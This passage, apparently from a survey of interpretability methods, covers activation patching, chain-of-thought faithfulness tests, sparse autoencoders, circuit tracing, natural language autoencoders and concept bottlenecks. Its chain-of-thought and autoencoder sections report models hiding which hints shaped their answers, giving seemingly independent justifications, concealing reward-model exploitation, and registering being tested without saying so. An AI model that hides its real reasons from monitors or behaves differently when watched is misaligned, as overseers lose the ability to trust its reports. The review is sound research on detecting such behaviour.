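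If erasing the directions changes the model's output, the cause may not be the loss of grammatical number. If plural subjects in the sample were mostly groups of people, the erased directions may also have encoded whether the subject was people. If the output doesn't change, the model may still hold the information in a form that linear probes miss. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such refinements reduce false discoveries but still don't establish that a model uses the information found in it.

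### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular component can carry the difference between two runs. In the standard form, described in *Weight Patching* (2026), researchers run the model on a clean prompt and then on a corrupted prompt that lacks the deciding information. They then run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the clean run. The component can be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron or a feature from a learned dictionary.

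Take "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt, and replace "France" with "somewhere" to get the corrupted one. The measure is how far the logit of "Paris" is ahead of the logit of "Rome". Suppose the lead is 4.0 in the clean run and 1.0 in the corrupted run, where "Paris" is still the more likely guess. The researcher copies in one attention head's output at the last position, and the lead rises to 3.4. The share of the effect restored is

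$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{3.4 - 1.0}{4.0 - 1.0} = 0.8$$

So the head's clean output is enough to restore 80 percent of the difference, but that doesn't mean the head is responsible for 80 percent of it. A second head might also restore 80 percent on its own, and the first may only be passing on what earlier layers computed. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Both contain "The capital of", so a component that handles only those words has the same activation in both runs and scores zero. When the two runs barely differ, the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which uses a ratio of this form, excludes cases where the gap is 0.05 or less.

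When the researcher patches in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, the hydra effect can hide a cause because backup components compensate for the missing one. Suppose the patch removes the head's 2.4, but a later head adds back 2.0. The lead falls only from 4.0 to 3.6, which is 13 percent of the difference between the runs, compared with 80 percent in the earlier test. The researcher can expose the backup by holding the later head at its clean value while patching the earlier one.

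*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure self-repair. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes instead that other components already oppose the head in the intact model. For example, a later component might subtract 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.2 without any repair. Under either account, the 0.2 drop is smaller than the head's own contribution of 0.5.

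Patching one component at a time can also miss what two components do together. Suppose head A feeds head B. Overwriting A makes B recompute its output from the new value, while overwriting B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows whether B would have the same effect if A had changed. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) considered all explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less in the components' outputs. For idealized linear connections, patching one component at a time cannot detect 30 percent of the dimensions of that class with two components, or 71 percent with five.

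In three real language models, patching the components separately did not miss the interaction entirely, but in 171 of 185 runs the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both together. They also ran the missing experiment on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the median run, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size. The usual assumption therefore held up well there, though Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

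A null result is harder to interpret. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that patching single layers found no layer responsible for recovering the correct token. The experiment can't distinguish a cause spread over many layers from a local one that the patches missed. The researchers excluded one model because its results were impossible for a valid patch and pointed to a fault in the code.

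Large models have too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects of patching with attribution patching, which multiplies each activation's change by the gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes this method as a first-order approximation. The method therefore fails in the same way as the spam filter's gradient, and a tester should confirm important estimates with real patches.

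### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. But written reasoning, like any other explanation, can be plausible without being faithful.

The usual test plants a hint. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint toward a wrong option, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that option. The score is

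$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 switched answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but 35.5 percent for hints that the model had chosen the same option before.

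These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. A second method, which searched for key phrases before using a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. Young also found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39 percent in an earlier experiment of the same design. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and changes to the model may explain the difference. A model's faithfulness score is therefore of little use without the hints and judging rules behind it.

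Users who see only the final answer learn less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 such cases for words related to the hint. In 55.4 percent, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, not necessarily unfaithful. The three small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where they switched answers. When they sampled 16 responses per question, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion rose to almost 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. More samples barely helped with hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. The distinction is fair, but a user normally gets only one explanation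 and needs it to mention the professor's opinion if that opinion decided the answer.

Models may be less able to hide what influenced an answer when the task forces them to reason in writing. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) compared plain hints with hints that a model had to decode, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4". The 11 models followed plain hints without mentioning them up to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option with no hint. For coded hints, the largest increase was 5 points. The models may have been unable to decode those hints without writing, so they could become more able to use such hints silently as they improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, and that its reasoning is shorter and less informative than its predecessor's. In some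 tests, OpenAI planted changes that shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

Hint tests cover only one kind of failure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends two more tests. If corrupting the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need what it wrote. If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

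A model's explanation of its answer can be incomplete and still help predict its other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how 18 models would answer slightly altered questions, with and without the models' explanations of their original answers. The explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy, but between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women and explained that it avoided active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

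Evidence about internal states also does not establish that the written reasoning is informative, so a tester who needs evidence of both has to collect it separately. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and ablations to find internal representations that influenced how models reasoned about security flaws, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common label. In tests with hints from an authority, the monitor correctly identified changed answers, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

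| Technique | Access needed | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and integrated gradients | Weights, or gradients from the owner | How sensitive the output is to small changes, or how its difference from a stated baseline divides among inputs | What removing one input would do, unless the model is nearly linear |
| Removal and SHAP | Repeated queries, preferably with logits | The effect of a particular replacement, or an average over many combinations | The effect of true absence, or from SHAP scores alone, how inputs interact |
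| Probes | Hidden states and labeled examples | That a classifier can recover the information | That the model uses it |
| Probes followed by erasure | The above, plus permission to edit hidden states | That the output depends on something in the erased directions | That the named information was the only thing erased |
| Activation patching | Permission to record and overwrite activations | That a component can restore or disrupt a behavior for given prompts | That it is the only cause, or has the same effect when other components change |
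| Written reasoning | The full reasoning text, plus control of the prompt for hint tests | Which factors the model mentions, and whether it omits a planted one | That the text includes every factor behind the answer |

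## Breaking a network into features, circuits and descriptions

Probes and patches work on the parts a network already has, such as layers, attention heads and neurons. Those parts often mix several things together, so researchers also train additional networks to split hidden states into units that people can interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version:

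$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder turns the hidden state $x$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes

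$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, so it penalizes using more features or using them more strongly. Neither term rewards features for being readable.

The three directions from the earlier superposition example can serve as a tiny dictionary: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the hidden state is (2, 0.1) and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Here are four ways to rewrite it:

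| Strengths of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.058, 1.115, 1 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| 2.058, 0.115, 0 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0125 | 0.195 | 0.2075 |

The first two rows reproduce the hidden state exactly but have a higher loss than A alone. The last row comes from an encoder whose rows are the three directions, with an offset of −0.05 for each feature. A gets 2 − 0.05 = 1.95, and ReLU sets the negative readings for B and C to zero. The penalty has lowered A slightly below its best-fitting strength. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths, a method called TopK. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

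Either way there is a residual. In the example, the missing 0.1 might be noise, or it might be the only trace of feature B. The loss is the same in both cases, because it measures only the size of the error, not how the missing part would have affected later layers.

### Putting the reconstruction back

A few dozen readable features are weak evidence that a dictionary is good. They may have been picked from millions, and they don't show what the residual contains. Autoencoders can even find readable features in networks with random weights. A more informative test replaces the real hidden state with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and measures how much the model's loss rises. If the later layers need something in the residual, the predictions get worse, even when the residual is small.

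Researchers often convert the result into a percentage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines "loss recovered" as

$$\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{recon}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

where CE is the model's loss with the hidden state set to zero, reconstructed or left alone. Setting the whole hidden state to zero wrecks the model, so the denominator is huge. If the clean loss is 2, the zeroed loss is 12 and the reconstruction gives 2.5, the score is 95 percent, although a rise of 0.5 is severe. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent. By their preferred measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

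The percentage also barely separates good dictionaries from worse ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one dictionary for the small model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.997 with a training budget of 500 million, and another scored 0.995 with a budget of 5 million.

Reporting the plain rise in loss is better, but the same rise means more when the original loss is low. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Suppose a family of models follows the curve

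$$L = 1.5 + kC^{-0.1}$$

where $C$ is training compute. A rise from 4.0 to 4.1 takes the model back to 68 percent of its compute, since $(2.5/2.6)^{10} \approx 0.68$. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 takes it back to 16 percent, since $(0.5/0.6)^{10} \approx 0.16$. The curve is invented, but the effect is general for curves that flatten toward a floor.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that variance explained, the most common alternative to measuring loss, can be badly misleading. Language models produce a few enormous activations, which can put nearly all the variation between hidden states along a single direction. An autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, which raises its score. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share.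 For Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor is about 890. The autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

The same direction also distorts which features researchers choose to study. They often rank features by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. For 50 features picked at random, the figure was 19 to 27. The features that look most important can therefore be the least worth describing. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterward, at least 73 percent of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match, and the damage to predictions fell by up to 44 percent.

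Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead adjusted the language model to work with a fixed dictionary. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, this cut the performance loss by 30 to 55 percent. However, any transparency claim based on the dictionary then applies to the adjusted model, not the original.

A small rise in loss is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to explain a network. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have one entry for every possible hidden state. It would reconstruct each state perfectly with a single active feature without explaining anything.

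### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the features present at one point in the network but does not show how the network computed them. A transcoder is instead trained to imitate an MLP, predicting the MLP's output from its input through a large set of sparsely active features. Because these features substitute for the MLP's computation, researchers can calculate how earlier features drive later ones.

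Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model this way left the most likely next token unchanged on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

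Fifty percent is too low to treat the replacement as the model. For a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct it. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the real run and add an error term, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, wherever the imitation falls short. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, output logits and errors, and the arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

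$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the source's activation times the strength of the connection. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.5 from "Texas" features, 1.0 from "say a capital" features and 0.5 from error nodes. A sixth of its input then comes from computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Error nodes have no label and no incoming arrows, so the tracing stops there.

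The graph gives exactly the same logits as the model when the errors are included. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the graph captures the right mechanism. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show information arriving from the word "Dallas" but not why the model attended to that word. Pruning then removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behavior the graph accounts for by about 20 percent.

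Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized the sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas.

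The researchers labeled each active feature by looking at other texts that activate it, then grouped features with related meanings. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

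After fixing the labels and groups, they tested the graph on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but did not affect "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

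The best evidence comes from swapping one state's features for another's. The researchers traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features where "Texas" features had been. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not predict that answer. Some of the feature-to-feature results are weaker evidence, because the way the researchers hold activations fixed guarantees that certain effects agree with the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's output.

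Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A developer who shows five good graphs should therefore say how many prompts they tried. Outsiders can check how often the graphs give insight for open models, since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for generating them.

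### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

and trains the components so that each is simple and only a few matter for any one input. Suppose $P_1$ handles French and $P_2$ handles plurals. Removing $P_1$ should then leave the output on English text unchanged, and removing $P_2$ should not.

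The method is appealing because its components describe what the network does with its input and add up to the original weights, so no part of the weights is left out. The approximation comes from running the network with only the few components marked as relevant, which may change its output. A tester would measure that change just as for an autoencoder. The method is newer than sparse autoencoders, and researchers first demonstrated it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew.

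### Descriptions written by models

A dictionary with millions of features needs millions of labels, so researchers have language models write them. One model is given passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. A second model is given only the description and new text, and predicts the feature's activation at each token. The description's score depends on how well the predictions match the recorded activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this method for GPT-2's neurons in 2023, and others later applied it to dictionary features.

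The prediction step makes this a real test, but the choice of passages can make its results misleading. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "stop" received a high score. Suppose a text contains "stop" 100 times, ten of them in those two phrases. Predicting activity at every "stop" finds all ten cases, so recall is 100 percent, but the other 90 predictions are wrong, so precision is 10 percent. If most test passages come from places where the feature is active, those 90 errors rarely appear. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

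A description can also predict well by naming something that merely accompanies the feature's real trigger. If every recipe in the test text mentions chocolate, "recipes" and "chocolate" predict equally well. Only testing on different text or editing the feature would tell us which description is right.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature without using example passages. It inserts the feature's direction into a language model, which completes the phrase "The target concept is:". The model learns to do this from existing descriptions, so it could also learn their faults.

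### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a short text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to produce the original hidden state. Training minimizes

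$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ the text and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

This loss does not require readable English. Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first train both on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. Training on the summaries alone brings the variance explained to 30 to 40 percent, and further training raises it to between 60 and 80 percent.

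NLA texts helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For a message that mentioned vodka, the texts referred to Russian before that word appeared and well before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated. They also edited an NLA text about a half-finished rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and added the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original texts to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

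Other researchers have found that the texts depend on the hidden state and not just on the words the model is reading. This is easy to check with *taboo* models, which researchers train to conceal a secret word. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three such models processed the same prompt, and the NLA texts gave a different answer for each. The texts contained the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues recovered the word for most of their taboo models by describing how each model's hidden state differed from the original model's.

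NLA texts also contain many false statements, including made-up quotations and names of people who don't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is to be expected. A text can identify a hidden state without correctly describing what the state does, and the training score rewards only identification. In their example, a text describes a state as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the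 reader's social class would not change the score. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score by bringing the result closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

Experiments support this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the texts, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, but losing a false claim related to the passage hurt it more than losing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld interpret this to mean that the score measures closeness rather than truth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and found that, late in training, the texts became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the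 score compares a reconstruction with only one hidden state, so it does not reward a text for ruling out other accounts of that state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial answer, because they treat the texts as hypotheses and check them in other ways besides the score. In one experiment, the system prompt told the model that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text, and steering the model with the difference, made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice, but deny that it shows the state is a belief about rewards, since a stored instruction or a leaning toward certain outputs could respond in the same way.

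The disagreement matters most when nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested. They examined the NLA texts for 50 tokens of each response and counted the response if any text mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5 percent of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a state that registers artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. The results are good evidence that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, and weaker evidence that the difference is a belief about being tested.

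Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than either kind of evidence supports. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate the part that identifies a state from the part that says what it does, and mark the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. This seems right and would take little effort. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

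Another limitation is that an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Do sparse autoencoders help in practice?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders by giving an AI agent various sets of tools and having it look for the root cause of a model's behavior. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably raise the success rate in any setup. They revealed features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits.

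The comparison somewhat favors NLAs. The NLA began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about reward models, while the sparse autoencoder was trained only on generic text. In an earlier version of the task, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target. That is a fair defense of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't help an auditor who can't get the data.

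Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported another negative result in March 2025. Simple linear probes on hidden states detected harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts better than probes on sparse autoencoder features did, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Poor dictionaries may cause some of these failures, and Delisle and Tan's correction shows that dictionaries can be improved. But they also cite SAEBench, a benchmark in which a better trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction did not reliably make dictionaries better at detecting or separating concepts.

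A stronger reply is that detecting known concepts is the wrong use of a dictionary. A probe needs labeled examples of something the researcher already suspects, while a dictionary can reveal patterns that nobody thought to label. Researchers can also use its features to check a hypothesis from another source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features supported this, because features for "ends with 91" at the original problem influenced the final answer more than the features for the tool's result did.

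## Architectures designed to be interpretable and what they guarantee

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and NLAs describe a network that has already been trained, and their descriptions can be wrong. Some researchers design the network itself to compute with the parts people want to read. Each of these designs guarantees something by construction, but usually less than the word "interpretable" suggests, and most of them reduce accuracy or require more computing power.

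### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two stages as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In the main example, $x$ is a knee x-ray, $\hat{c}$ is a list of scores for concepts such as "bone spurs", and $\hat{y}$ is a grade for the severity of arthritis. The construction guarantees that the x-ray can affect the grade only through the scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, they can correct that score and recompute the grade with $f$.

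Changing a concept score shows the radiologist how the model's prediction depends on that score, but not what causes arthritis. A model might rely on swelling, which goes along with arthritis but doesn't cause it. Lowering the swelling score would then lower the predicted grade, although reducing the real swelling wouldn't treat the arthritis. The construction also leaves $g$ unexplained, because it is an ordinary deep network.

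The effect of a bottleneck on accuracy depends on the task. With ten concepts and 36,369 x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. With 112 concepts and photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5 percent of birds and the bottleneck models between 20 and 24 percent. The bottleneck model with the 20 percent error rate was trained with both stages together, which lets $f$ influence what the concept scores contain.

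### Concept leakage

Suppose a model scores "bone spurs" at 0.90 when the space in the joint is normal and at 0.99 when it is narrow. A reader sees "bone spurs: yes" in both cases. But $f$ can learn to raise the grade whenever the score exceeds 0.95, so that the grade depends on joint space through a score with a different label. This is concept leakage. One common definition uses mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

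$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In the first, the model's representation of concept $i$ contains more information about the answer $Y$ than the true concept does. In the second, one concept's score contains information about another concept. The bone-spur score leaks in both ways.

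Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They compared each of these x-ray models with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. A model that passes on only the concept should do no better than the oracle. Models whose two stages were trained together had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while the oracle's were between 0.59 and 0.80. One concept alone gave an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 the model reached with all ten, so that concept's score carried nearly all of the model's information about arthritis.

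Margeloiu and colleagues also produced heatmaps in which the "wing pattern" concept depended on the whole bird. They warn that the heatmap method may be at fault, so the comparison with the oracle is much better evidence.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the concept stage first, without the answers, doesn't stop its scores from carrying extra information about the answers. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in a collection with no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so a model that used only the concepts would be right half the time. The actual model was right 69 percent of the time. A score for "is a 4" depends on how much an image looks like a 4, which varies among the other digits, and the second stage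 had learned to use those differences.

In one test, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had labeled concepts for only two of them. When those two disagree, the third decides the answer, and the correct labels contain no information about it. A network given the correct labels scored 0.875, while the bottleneck model scored 0.999. The score is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Two other remedies also failed. Adding a spare, unlabeled slot for the missing concept didn't keep extra information out of the other slots, and when the concept representations were forced to be uncorrelated, each one still contained information about the others.

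Rounding every concept score to yes or no works better against leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes two artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Models with unrounded scores were still highly accurate, but rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50 percent. Parisini and colleagues treat models with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image, since ten of them can distinguish 1,024 cases.

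### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because in real applications nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. For example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles without the concept "scales", so if nobody labeled scales, the model has to get that information some other way.

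Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model built to avoid leakage identified 48 percent of birds correctly. A hybrid with 500 additional unlabeled activations identified 73 percent, and its concept scores were almost exactly as accurate as the first model's.

Espinosa Zarlenga found several leaky models whose accuracy didn't rise when experimenters corrected their concepts to the true values. The hybrid avoided this because its training added a penalty for wrong answers given after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values. The penalty pushes the model to keep using the named concepts and to use the extra activations only for information the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies this missing information and leaves each concept's own information where an intervention can change it.

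The hybrid also seemed to use the concepts much as the model without leakage did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five activations with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 entries on average, compared with 4.5 for two leak-resistant models trained from different random starts. Without the extra penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most complaints about leakage and interpretability are unfalsifiable when the concept list is incomplete. Critics say that leaky models are less interpretable but don't define "interpretable", and by the field's usual measures the hybrid is as good or better. This is a fair objection to the general claim that leakage destroys interpretability, but leakage can still be evidence against a specific claim of transparency. If an owner says that a bird classifier decides by 22 named concepts, the jump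 from 48 to 73 percent is strong evidence against that claim, because most of the improvement has to come from something else.

Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But a model that predicts only from yes-or-no concepts does explain its own predictions completely, in the sense that anyone with the scores and $f$ can recompute them, though it is wrong more often.

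Where the leak occurs also matters for testing. The hybrid keeps its unlabeled activations separate, so the owner can report how much they contribute. When the extra information is hidden in the decimals of the "bone spurs" score, that single number combines the contribution of bone spurs with that of everything else.

### Concept bottlenecks for language

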